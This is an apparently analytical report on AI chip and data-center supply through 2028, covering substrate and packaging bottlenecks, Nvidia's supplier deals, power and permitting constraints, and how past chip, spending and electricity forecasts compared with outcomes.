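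A package substrate is a small, dense circuit board between the packaged chip and the server's main board. AI chips use substrates insulated with ABF, a film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Japan's Ibiden is believed to hold more than half of the market for high-performance substrates. Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea also supply these substrates.

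Nvidia, AMD and hyperscalers have been reserving ABF substrate capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026). A buyer that seeks in 2027 to add capacity for 2028 may find little left.

Ibiden, for example, expects expanded capacity at its existing Ono plant to start ramping up in the first quarter of 2028, about 15 months after Nvidia announced its funding. In November 2026, Ibiden committed another $1.07 billion to the site, but that production will start only in the fiscal year beginning in April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). The money is the first part of a project for four new factory buildings, which could cost about $12.5 billion and will start production too late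 to help with a shortage in 2028.

Testing is the last of these steps and the easiest to expand. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese company, aims to have new US facilities in high-volume production by April 2027, about six months after Nvidia announced the deal. Nvidia expects its total testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027.

### Nvidia pays for its suppliers' factories

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers. It will pay some of them in advance, which helps them build new production lines and reserves the output for Nvidia. The table's terms come from 杨's *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026), except the sum for Amkor, which is from Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Capacity Push Changes the CIO AI Infrastructure Model* (2026).

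| Supplier | Planned expansion | Support from Nvidia | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates, to 3× the Ono plant's current capacity | Prepayment of several billion dollars | Ramp begins in early 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates in Taiwan | Capacity reservation | Starts in spring 2027, full by mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates from existing and new lines in South Korea | Supply agreement | Existing lines immediately |
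| Amkor | Interposer wafers in South Korea, to more than 4× | $1.3 billion agreement | End of 2028 |
| KYEC | Testing in the US | $1.1 billion prepayment | April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical engines in Taiwan, 15× | Joint expansion plan | Mid-2027, with another doubling planned by the end of 2028 |

Optical engines turn electrical signals into light so that chips can exchange data over fiber. Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion packaging agreement from July. The later Amkor deal brought the total to nearly $3 billion.

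In November, Nvidia added an agreement with Kinsus, which plans to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level by the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also investing billions of dollars in new SPIL packaging lines in Taiwan, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), but the full increase will not arrive until mid-2029.

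Nvidia's October agreements aim to raise substrate capacity to 2.5 times the current level over three years, or about 1.36-fold a year. If chip area grows at the same pace and computing power per unit of area grows 1.35-fold a year, Nvidia's computing-power output would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Output would then grow 6-fold over three years, compared with almost 16-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The Kinsus deal will add to the October target, and capacity may not grow evenly, but Nvidia does not seem to be buying enough substrates for its computing-power output to grow 2.5-fold a year.

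The deals will add less to world supply than to Nvidia's. A prepayment that gets a factory built increases the total supply of chips, but a reservation on an existing line mostly takes capacity away from other buyers. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD has also invested in suppliers. Martin argues that Nvidia's financial strength is contributing to the shortages. Most of the capacity in these deals does not exist yet, and Frontier points out that a delay at one step, such as testing, can hold back chips even if every other supplier delivers on time.

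### Which step will limit output in 2027 and 2028?

**In 2027, memory is the most likely limit.** Nvidia's Colette Kress singled it out when explaining why supply would fall short of demand. Packaging capacity should grow by at least 50% during the year, while the new memory factories will barely have started. IDC also forecasts another fall in phone and PC shipments, which suggests the memory shortage will continue. The main evidence against this view is that TSMC describes its CoWoS packaging capacity as extremely tight. Packaging could still be the limit if equipment arrives late.

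**Leading-edge wafers are most likely to limit chip production in 2028, if demand holds up.** A company that foresees a packaging shortage as late as early 2027 can still order equipment in time, but it is already too late to start a new wafer factory. Weak phone sales will not free up many of these wafers, because sales are falling mainly for cheap phones, which mostly use older processes. Substrates are the next most likely limit, because buyers have already reserved so much of the capacity.

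AsiaAI.FYI expects packaging to remain a significant bottleneck through at least 2028. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, expects no surplus of memory chips before 2029, according to the German news report *Nvidia-CEO Jensen Huang gibt Entwarnung* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to get cheaper and has cut its forecast of demand for it in 2028, which suggests that the memory shortage will ease. SemiAnalysis's view deserves more weight than Huang's on this point, because companies that sell scarce goods, or want suppliers to build more factories, benefit when others expect a shortage to last.

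If SemiAnalysis's December forecast of falling accelerator spending is right, manufacturing may not limit chip numbers in 2028. Factories that Nvidia helped pay for would open when demand was weaker. Prices would probably fall, and each dollar could buy more computing power than the spending forecasts assume.

### What could change supply suddenly?

A disruption in Taiwan would do the most damage to chip supply. A war or blockade could stop most of the world's leading-edge chip production for months or years. Earthquakes are more likely but usually less serious. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70% of its factory equipment within ten hours.

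Even a long stoppage would leave existing chips outside Taiwan running. On the lower packaging path, the world would have about 117 million H100e at the end of 2027. If all shipments stopped for the first half of 2028 and then resumed on schedule, the stock would end the year at about 190 million instead of 240 million. If they stopped for the whole year, it would stay at 117 million. The actual losses would be slightly smaller, because China and South Korea also make some AI chips.

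Factories outside Taiwan offer only partial protection. TSMC makes wafers in Arizona, but some still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor's expansion in Arizona and South Korea should reduce that dependence, but Nvidia's agreements with Unimicron, Kinsus and SPIL will increase it by adding more substrate and packaging capacity in Taiwan.

US export controls on AI chips mainly affect who gets them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell most of the chips China can't buy to other customers. Controls reduce the total computing power produced when they lead designers to make slower chips for China. An H20 needs as much packaging as an H100 and more HBM, but has only 15% of the H100's rated speed, so making a million H20s in place of H100s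 reduces the world's total by 850,000 H100e.

Controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM limit Huawei's production but have little effect on the world total, since Huawei's estimated 530,000 H100e in 2025 was only about 4% of that year's additions. Chinese controls on materials could reduce world production more. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths and has restricted exports of both. A chip or machine may contain only a tiny amount of such a material, but a manufacturer without a substitute would have to stop production once its stockpile ran out.

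## Can the chips be housed and powered?

Data centers under construction can probably hold most of the AI chips made in 2027. The outlook for 2028 is less certain, because builders have not started most of the US sites due that year and the next chips' electricity needs are hard to predict.

### From H100e to gigawatts

The power needed for a forecast number of chips is their computing power in H100e times the watts each H100e needs, doubled to allow for everything else at the site. The table shows this calculation for 100 million H100e.

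| Chip | Watts per H100e | Chips alone | Whole data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,270 | 127 GW | 254 GW |
| H100 | 700 | 70 GW | 140 GW |
| B300 | 550 | 55 GW | 110 GW |
| Illustrative 2028 chip | 350 | 35 GW | 70 GW |

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, provides a rough check on these figures. Its eight buildings are meant to reach 1.2 GW, according to The Information, and Epoch AI expected the site to hold about 1 million H100e by November 2026. That is about 1,200 watts of site power per H100e, close to the 1,100 watts in the B300 row.

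The 350 watts in the last row is an assumption. Power per H100e fell by only about a fifth in the three years from the H100 to the B300, but the largest sites have improved faster. Epoch AI found that since 2024 the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. These rates imply about 1.4 times as much computing power per watt each year. SemiAnalysis's spending forecasts for 2028 include about $15 of accelerators per watt. At $4,100 to $6,400 per H100e, the range in the earlier spending scenarios, each H100e would need 270 to 430 watts.

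Power forecasts can therefore change a lot even if the number of chips stays the same. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI power demand by a third. According to 456X Semi-AI, 60% of the reduction for 2030 came from lower expected wattage per chip.

On the lower of the two packaging paths, the world adds 67 million H100e in 2027 and 125 million in 2028. If the new chips need 450 watts per H100e in 2027 and 350 in 2028, they will require about 60 GW and 88 GW of data-center power.

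### Forecasts of data-center power to 2028

Official forecasts usually give electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, while builders give capacity in gigawatts. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, but data centers rarely run at full power, so their capacity has to be well above their average draw.

In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, forecast that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. It assumed that data centers use half their capacity on average, which gives a capacity of 74 to 132 GW. The International Energy Agency forecast in April 2025 that data centers worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those years would give about 720 TWh in 2028.

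Both forecasts cover all data centers, not only those for AI. They predate the 2026 jump in AI spending and now look low. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that the US grid supplied about 64 GW to data centers in 2025, including those that mine cryptocurrency. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 121 GW of US additions from 2027 to 2030, including 72 GW in 2027 and 2028. Adding those 72 GW to the 2025 figure gives 136 GW, just above the top of the Berkeley range, without counting anything built in 2026.

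SemiAnalysis expects faster growth. In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25 GW. The higher number has much better support, because satellite images showed more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Two weeks later, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecast that the US would add 62 GW in 2028.

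These forecasts can be compared with the power that the chips would need:

- **2027:** At 900 watts per H100e for the whole site, 50 GW would hold about 56 million H100e, somewhat fewer than the 67 million on the packaging path. If SemiAnalysis's gigawatts leave out cooling, the sites could hold more.
- **2028:** About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the US. If that share holds, 62 GW of US additions implies about 86 GW worldwide, almost exactly the 88 GW that the chips would need.

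Rystad forecasts tighter capacity. It expects the US to add 72 GW over the two years, which implies about 100 GW worldwide, but the new chips would need 148 GW. Roughly a third of them would have nowhere to run, or more if some of the capacity goes to ordinary computing.

Weaker demand would remove the problem. SemiAnalysis forecast in December that companies outside China would install only 38 GW of AI computing capacity in 2028, well below what either forecast implies builders could provide.

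### What makes a site late

Going from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection alone takes 7 to 10 years.

Speculative projects make the queues longer. In April 2026, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large electricity users, mostly data centers, compared with the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of those requests "phantom" demand. Texas now charges at least $100,000 to study a request and asks for proof that the developer controls the site, which has slowed speculative filings.

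Large electricity users have also signed construction or supply agreements for 183 GW, equal to 22% of peak US demand in 2025, according to the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern US, this committed demand is three times the dependable capacity Wood Mackenzie expects from planned power plants.

Electrical equipment also causes delays. Suppliers quote three to five years for one part of a large transformer, and GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked up for three to four years on their main equipment lines. New factories take two to three years to open. Large buyers order before construction starts and pay deposits to hold their place, which pushes smaller companies further back.

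Skilled workers are scarce too. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. In Abilene, builders have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. Some companies now assemble parts of their data centers in factories, where they need fewer specialists.

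A site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius had several of these problems. In March 2025 its developer promised to build the first 50 megawatts in four months and reach 100 megawatts by the end of the year. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The building's shell went up quickly, but cooling and electrical equipment took much longer, and only about 25 megawatts was running in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 megawatts took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

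### Were half of the sites for 2026 late?

In the spring of 2026, news outlets reported that up to half of the US data centers planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. Patrizio (2026) repeated the claim in late July in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. It came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which compared developers' announced opening dates with the sites under construction and found that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW due in 2026 was being built. AllMind's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* gives the total due as 16 GW and explains that because construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, a site where work has not begun cannot open by the end of the year.

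Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied in June that Sightline had missed many real projects and counted many unrealistic ones. SemiAnalysis works from filings, equipment orders and satellite images, and estimates opening dates itself. It found that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW of their own data centers. It had already forecast that most projects not yet under construction would open in 2028 or later, regardless of the dates their developers gave. Over six months, its forecast of the North American capacity hyperscalers would own at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and its forecast of the capacity they would rent had changed by less than 5%.

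Both sides could be right about the sites they count. If developers promise 12 GW and only 6 GW arrives on time, half the promised capacity is late, but an analyst who forecast 6 GW from the start would not need to revise that forecast.

SemiAnalysis's method is more useful for a chip forecast, which depends on how much capacity will open rather than how many promises developers will break. However, the 1% figure shows only that SemiAnalysis's forecast was stable, and only a count of the capacity running at the end of 2026 can test whether it was accurate. SemiAnalysis also had a financial interest in defending its data, because it sells them.

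The gap between announcements and construction extends beyond 2026. Wood Mackenzie counts 331 GW of disclosed US data-center capacity, but only about 40% of it is under active development, according to the American Public Power Association.

### Texas and the 5.8 gigawatts

On November 13, SemiAnalysis pushed back 5.8 GW of US capacity. The main cause probably began before the midterm elections, to which the delay is often linked. On August 3, 2026, Texas began to audit all the data centers waiting for a grid connection. On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, froze state environmental permits for data centers, including the air permits they need to run their own gas generators. Barkin and colleagues called a long freeze the biggest risk to their forecast, since Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity they expected the US to add in 2028.

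On November 3, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to stop approvals until the state passed new laws on data centers. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and new rules might not take effect until late summer. A freeze that investors had expected to last a few months could now last almost a year.

New York also imposed a one-year moratorium in July (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*), and Oregon stopped issuing some permits until July 2027. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. The analytics firm Orennia has a larger estimate, cited in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). GLJ Research's estimate is much smaller but covers only Texas, according to *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延，华尔街机构警告*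 (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

Published estimates range from 3 GW to 191 GW, mainly because the larger ones include all the capacity a pause might affect, while the smaller ones include only the capacity it would delay.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Orennia, cited by Wilden | 191 GW | Planned US capacity facing new risk after the elections |
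| Thomas | 159 GW | Planned capacity in the nine states |
| GLJ Research, cited by 财联社 | 13 GW | Texas capacity immediately exposed |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by EconoTimes | 5.8 GW | US capacity pushed back |
| Rystad Energy | About 3 GW | Texas capacity delayed if a new pause lasts until September 2027 |

Most pauses exempt sites where construction has already started. Rystad estimates that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is under construction or has a roof, and that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval.

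Texas then lifted its freeze on November 17, four days after SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast. Hinojosa has pledged a new freeze, but Republicans still control the state Senate, so the laws that would end it will require a deal between the parties. If the full 5.8 GW were still delayed at the end of 2028, about 7 million H100e would have no data center to run in, at 400 watts per H100e doubled to 800. That would be around 3% of the stock on the lower packaging path.

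A longer freeze, or similar freezes in other large states, would delay more capacity. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that local restrictions covered about 20 GW but threatened to delay only 1.5 GW. Its much higher estimate two months later suggests that it had underestimated how far the restrictions would spread.

### Can companies make their own electricity?

Companies that can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, usually from natural gas. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expected on-site generation to power more than half of new US data-center capacity each year by 2028. On this view, power doesn't limit how much capacity companies can build, because they can always get more of it by paying more.

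The economics support that view. 财联社 reports that Caterpillar's orders for Texas projects cover at least 1.1 GW of gas turbines worth about $1.2 billion, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. The accelerators for a gigawatt cost about $15 billion. The same article cites the research firm BNEF's estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $1.76 billion of revenue a month. Fuel, installation and backup equipment add to the cost of generation, and the revenue figure is before expenses. Even so, a buyer would clearly pay a lot to open a few months sooner.

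Paying more doesn't always bring power sooner, however, because makers of generating equipment have filled their delivery schedules into 2030. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power in 2026, about 20 GW of which were placed in the second quarter. But it expected only about 3 GW of US data-center capacity to run on such power by the end of the year.

On-site plants also need fuel and permits. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico was to run on two gas-turbine plants. The permit applications put each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for stricter federal rules. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public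 land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues pushed their estimate of the site's first power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

Power therefore partly limits how many chips can run through 2028. A company that ordered its generators in 2025 or early 2026 and has its permits can treat electricity simply as a cost, but one that starts in 2027 may not get enough power by the end of 2028 at any reasonable price. Over a longer period, as factories expand and new pipelines open, it becomes more accurate to treat power as a cost.

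### From delivery to operation

After chips reach their buyer, technicians still have to install them in racks, connect the power, cooling and network, and test the whole system. This takes weeks or months even in a finished building, and much longer if the building is late.

Construction milestones can make a site look closer to opening than it is. When the developer at Abilene "topped off" the eighth building, it had finished only the frame. The developer expected the full 1.2 GW by mid-2026. Epoch AI's data show about 510,000 H100e at the site in late May, half the planned total. At another Texas site, in Denton, the data-center company Core Scientific had planned to hand over 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data show about 40,000 H100e there by then and 250,000 expected six months later.

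On the lower packaging path, companies will have bought about 240 million H100e by the end of 2028. About 200 million of these will be running if installation takes one quarter, or about 170 million if it takes two.

A steady installation delay lowers running capacity but barely changes its growth rate, while a lengthening delay also slows growth. If installation took one quarter at the end of 2027 and two quarters a year later, running capacity would grow 1.8-fold in 2028 instead of 2.1-fold, with the same chip sales.

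Buyers have good reason to avoid leaving chips idle, because $15 billion of accelerators, spread over six years, costs about $210 million a month whether or not they are running. A company with several sites can send its chips to whichever building is ready, and one with no space can delay its orders. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that processors and memory could replace power and buildings as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. Buildings would then be finished before the chips arrived, and new chips could run as soon as technicians had installed and tested them.

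## How accurate have past forecasts of chips and spending been?

Most forecasts of AI chips and spending made in 2023 and 2024 were too low. Those for several years ahead were often too low by a factor of two or more. Some well-known forecasts from the late 1990s, about internet traffic and computers' electricity use, were too high by even larger factors.

Measuring a forecast's accuracy requires an actual outcome, such as reported revenue or the number of chips sold. Analysts often compare an old forecast with a newer one for the same year, but this shows only that opinion has changed, because the newer forecast can be wrong too.

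### Gartner's forecasts for 2028

In *Forecast Analysis*, a May 2024 report for the research firm Gartner, Priestley (2024) predicted that AI chips of all kinds would bring in $159 billion in 2028. Priestley's August update raised the figure to $198 billion, which meant growth of 30% a year from 2023. Nvidia alone reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the three months ending October 25, 2026.

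The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Gartner's total includes chips in phones, PCs and other devices, while Nvidia's data-center revenue excludes those but includes networking equipment and complete systems. Gartner's August forecast for data-center GPUs is a closer match. It was just over $51 billion for all of 2028, and Nvidia brought in twice that in its latest quarter. Nvidia's data-center business would have to shrink by almost 90% by 2028 for the forecast to come true.

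Gartner may also have defined GPU revenue narrowly, since it put the 2023 figure at only $13.1 billion. The AI chips Nvidia sold that year were worth about $29 billion at the average prices in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Gartner expected GPU revenue to grow 3.9-fold in five years. The same growth from $29 billion would give $114 billion in 2028, roughly what Nvidia's data-center business now takes in every three months. A narrow definition therefore explains only part of the error, because the forecast growth rate was also much too low.

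Gartner also expected growth to move out of data centers. In the May forecast, server accelerators made up only about a fifth of the 2028 total, because Priestley thought AI applications would increasingly run on PCs and phones.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews old forecasts by the market research firm Creative Strategies and other firms. It doesn't name most of the other firms, so readers can't check the originals. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. The outcomes for packaging and capex come from the trade-press and company figures in earlier sections.

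| Forecast | Date made | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers per month, late 2024 | August 2023 | 20,000–25,000 | Just over 30,000 |
| CoWoS wafers per month, 2025 | August 2023 | 25,000–30,000 | 70,000 by year-end |
| Memory-chip revenue, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion |
| All semiconductor revenue, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $631 billion |
| All semiconductor revenue, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $796 billion |
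| Global data-center capex, 2027 | May 2024 | $500 billion | $586 billion at five companies in the past four quarters |

Revenue from all semiconductors, the broadest total, was the easiest to predict because AI chips were still a small enough part of it that a large error about them barely affected the total. Similarly, Bajarin found that public cloud spending is close to a June 2024 forecast, even though AI makes up far more of it than analysts expected.

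The packaging forecast was the least accurate of those with a clear outcome. By the end of 2025, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 2.3 to 2.8 times what analysts had predicted a little over two years earlier for the whole industry. The analysts had also thought packaging was unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024, but Epoch AI found that it still limited AI chip production in 2025.

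Bajarin uses a January 2025 forecast to measure how far analysts had underestimated packaging capacity. That forecast, of more than 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, was itself at least 14% too high. Within 17 months, analysts' forecasts had gone from far too low to somewhat too high.

Another forecast, from June 2023, put the market for AI computing chips at $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027, which also implies growth of about 30% a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter, again including networking, equals 86% of that forecast for all of 2027. Bajarin now forecasts either $720 billion or $770 billion for 2027, as the review gives both figures. SemiAnalysis's November forecast for accelerators in the same year was $627 billion. These newer forecasts suggest that the old one was too low by a factor of five or six, but the actual error won't be known until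 2027 is over.

Some of Bajarin's other comparisons don't show a forecasting error. A July 2024 note predicted that the average data-center rack would draw 40 kilowatts in 2030. Bajarin compares this with Nvidia's newest racks, which draw 120 to 142 kilowatts, but the newest racks are a poor guide to the average. Bajarin also compares Broadcom's AI revenue in one quarter of fiscal 2026 with a forecast for fiscal 2025.

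### Why the forecasts were too low

Bajarin thinks that forecasters left out much of the demand for inference, especially from AI agents. One forecast from March 2023 counted the chips companies would buy to build models but left out those needed each time a customer used one. It assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large models over the next one to two years, adding $10 billion to $15 billion to the GPU market, or about $250 million per model.

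Leaving out inference can't explain the whole error. Nvidia's annual compute revenue rose by $91 billion between the fiscal years that ended in January 2023 and January 2025, six to nine times the predicted increase. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and used a larger share for research and development in 2024. If other buyers split their compute similarly, a forecast that left out inference would have been too low by a factor of about two. Forecasters must also have underestimated the demand for building models.

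Bajarin's other main explanation is that forecasters treated the equipment around the chip as a minor cost. One forecast of 2027 revenue from AI network switches rose from $8.5 billion in June 2023 to $15.2 billion eleven months later. Underestimating this equipment helps explain why forecasts of total data-center spending were too low, but it explains less about the chip forecasts, because accelerator counts aren't supposed to include switches.

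Prices also rose more than analysts expected. A 2024 forecast had memory revenue leveling off at $214 billion in 2026 and 2027. Bajarin now expects $550 billion to $570 billion in 2026, and the shortage has pushed memory prices up sharply. A forecast can therefore be much further off in dollars than in number of chips. The packaging miss of 2.3 to 2.8 times is more relevant to forecasts of chip numbers because it was measured in wafers, not dollars.

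Predictions of AI adoption in the same period were too high. In one survey, chief technology officers expected nearly universal use of AI by the end of 2024. Later surveys of chief information officers found that only 30% of companies had AI in production that year and 39% in 2025. Companies bought far more chips than analysts had predicted, even though their customers adopted AI more slowly than expected.

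### Scoring the AI 2027 compute forecast

The compute forecast behind AI 2027 is easier to score, because Dean published yearly figures in H100e. The table compares them with estimates based on Epoch AI's sales data. Dean published in April 2025, so the figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates of the past, not forecasts. The low estimate for 2026 assumes that second-half sales equal the first half's 12 million H100e. The high estimate assumes that the year's additions grow 2.5-fold, which is You's figure for the recent growth rate.

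| Year | Additions, Dean | Additions, Epoch data | Stock at year-end, Dean | Stock at year-end, Epoch data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2M | 1.3M | 4M | 1.6M |
| 2024 | 5M | 4.9M | 8.5M | 6.5M |
| 2025 | 11M | 13.5M | 18M | 20M |
| 2026 | 25M | 24–34M | 40M | 44–54M |

Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then and, assuming a one-quarter installation delay, 16 million were running. Both estimates are within about 11% of the forecast, a gap too small for the sales data to measure reliably.

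Two errors in Dean's forecast partly canceled out. Dean started from a higher stock at the end of 2024 than Epoch's data show, but expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, compared with about 3.1-fold in Epoch's data. Some of the difference in starting stock is probably because Epoch's data leave out many older chips. That omission doesn't affect additions in 2025, which were about 23% higher than Dean expected.

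The forecast for the end of 2025 also wasn't a very hard test, because it was made only nine months ahead and Dean already knew how much the largest buyers planned to spend that year. Multiplying Dean's starting stock by 2.3, the long-run yearly growth factor for Nvidia's total computing power, would have given almost 20 million.

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026 was made 20 months ahead. It will probably be too low by 10% to 35% if one counts chips sold. If installation takes one quarter, about 38 million to 42 million H100e would be running by then, very close to the forecast. Either way, it would be far more accurate than the long-range forecasts from 2023. Dean's figure of 100 million for 2027 also looks somewhat low, but only compared with other forecasts.

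Dean's forecast for the company with the most compute was similarly close. It predicted that the company would use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025 and spend $16 billion on compute, although another table in the same document gives $12.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which implies an average of around 1 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. It plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, while Dean forecast $40 billion.

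### Spending and power in the same forecast

Dean expected the world to spend $400 billion on AI data centers in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about right. Capex at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has been growing by around 70% a year, so their January and October plans for 2026 imply that they spent roughly $380 billion to $430 billion in 2025. That range leaves out other buyers but includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

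The spending forecast for 2026 was too low, since the four companies' current plans alone exceed it by at least 20%. Spending may have exceeded the forecast by more than chip numbers did because some of the money pays for land, buildings and equipment for chips that will be bought later.

The power forecast is harder to check. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e required more than 10 gigawatts. That figure seems to cover only the chips, because Epoch AI's database adds up their power ratings. Epoch AI doubles chip power to estimate what a whole data center needs, which gives roughly 1,330 watts per H100e. At that rate, the 16 million H100e running would need about 21 gigawatts, and the 20 million sold would need about 27.

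By that measure, the real requirement was 40% to 80% higher than Dean's forecast, even though Dean's chip count was nearly right. Most of the gap comes from the allowance for cooling and other equipment. Dean assumed that an H100, rated at 700 watts, needs 1,000 watts of data-center power, while Epoch's rule gives 1,400. With Dean's ratio, the chips running at the end of 2025 would have needed about 15 gigawatts, as forecast. OpenAI's Abilene site needs around 1,200 watts per H100e even with newer, more efficient chips, which suggests Epoch's allowance is closer to the truth.

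The gap will probably be wider in 2026. Dean expected all AI data centers to need 29 gigawatts at the end of that year. Dean also expected the world to add 25 million H100e in 2026. These alone would need more than 27 gigawatts at 1,100 watts per H100e, which is what a B300 needs under Epoch's rule.

### When forecasts were far too high

In the late 1990s, telecom executives and journalists often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim is usually traced to UUNET, an internet provider owned by the telecom company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce included it in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than 12-fold a year:

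2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, looked for evidence and found that traffic was only about doubling each year. That is 8-fold growth over three years, while the popular claim implied almost 2,000-fold. The faster rate had briefly been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, and people kept using it after growth had slowed.

Telecom companies raised huge sums to lay fiber-optic cable for the traffic they expected. Better equipment also let each fiber carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the length of cable. Much of the fiber went unused for years, prices collapsed, and many of the builders went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout. Demand for AI could likewise keep growing through a crash if companies had built for even faster growth.

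The 2023 surge in AI chips would have misled forecasters in the same way. Annual additions grew sixfold that year, to 1.3 million H100e. A forecaster who expected them to grow sixfold in each of the next two years would have predicted a total stock of about 56 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times the actual number.

Unlike fiber, which can sit unused in the ground for a decade and still be useful, an AI chip loses much of its value if it sits idle for three years. But AI chips aren't idle in 2026, because buyers want more than they can get. This shortage is good evidence of current demand, but it doesn't show whether there will be enough demand for the chips that companies plan to install in 2028.

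Forecasts of electricity use went wrong around the same time. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined Mills's estimates and found that they overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. For example, Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew around 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure. In 2010, data centers used only about 2% of US electricity.

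A more careful forecast also turned out too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that data centers' electricity use could nearly double in five years, to more than 100 TWh in 2011. The Berkeley laboratory later estimated that data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014. Operators had begun to run more work on each server and cool their buildings with less energy, and the 2008 recession had slowed server purchases.

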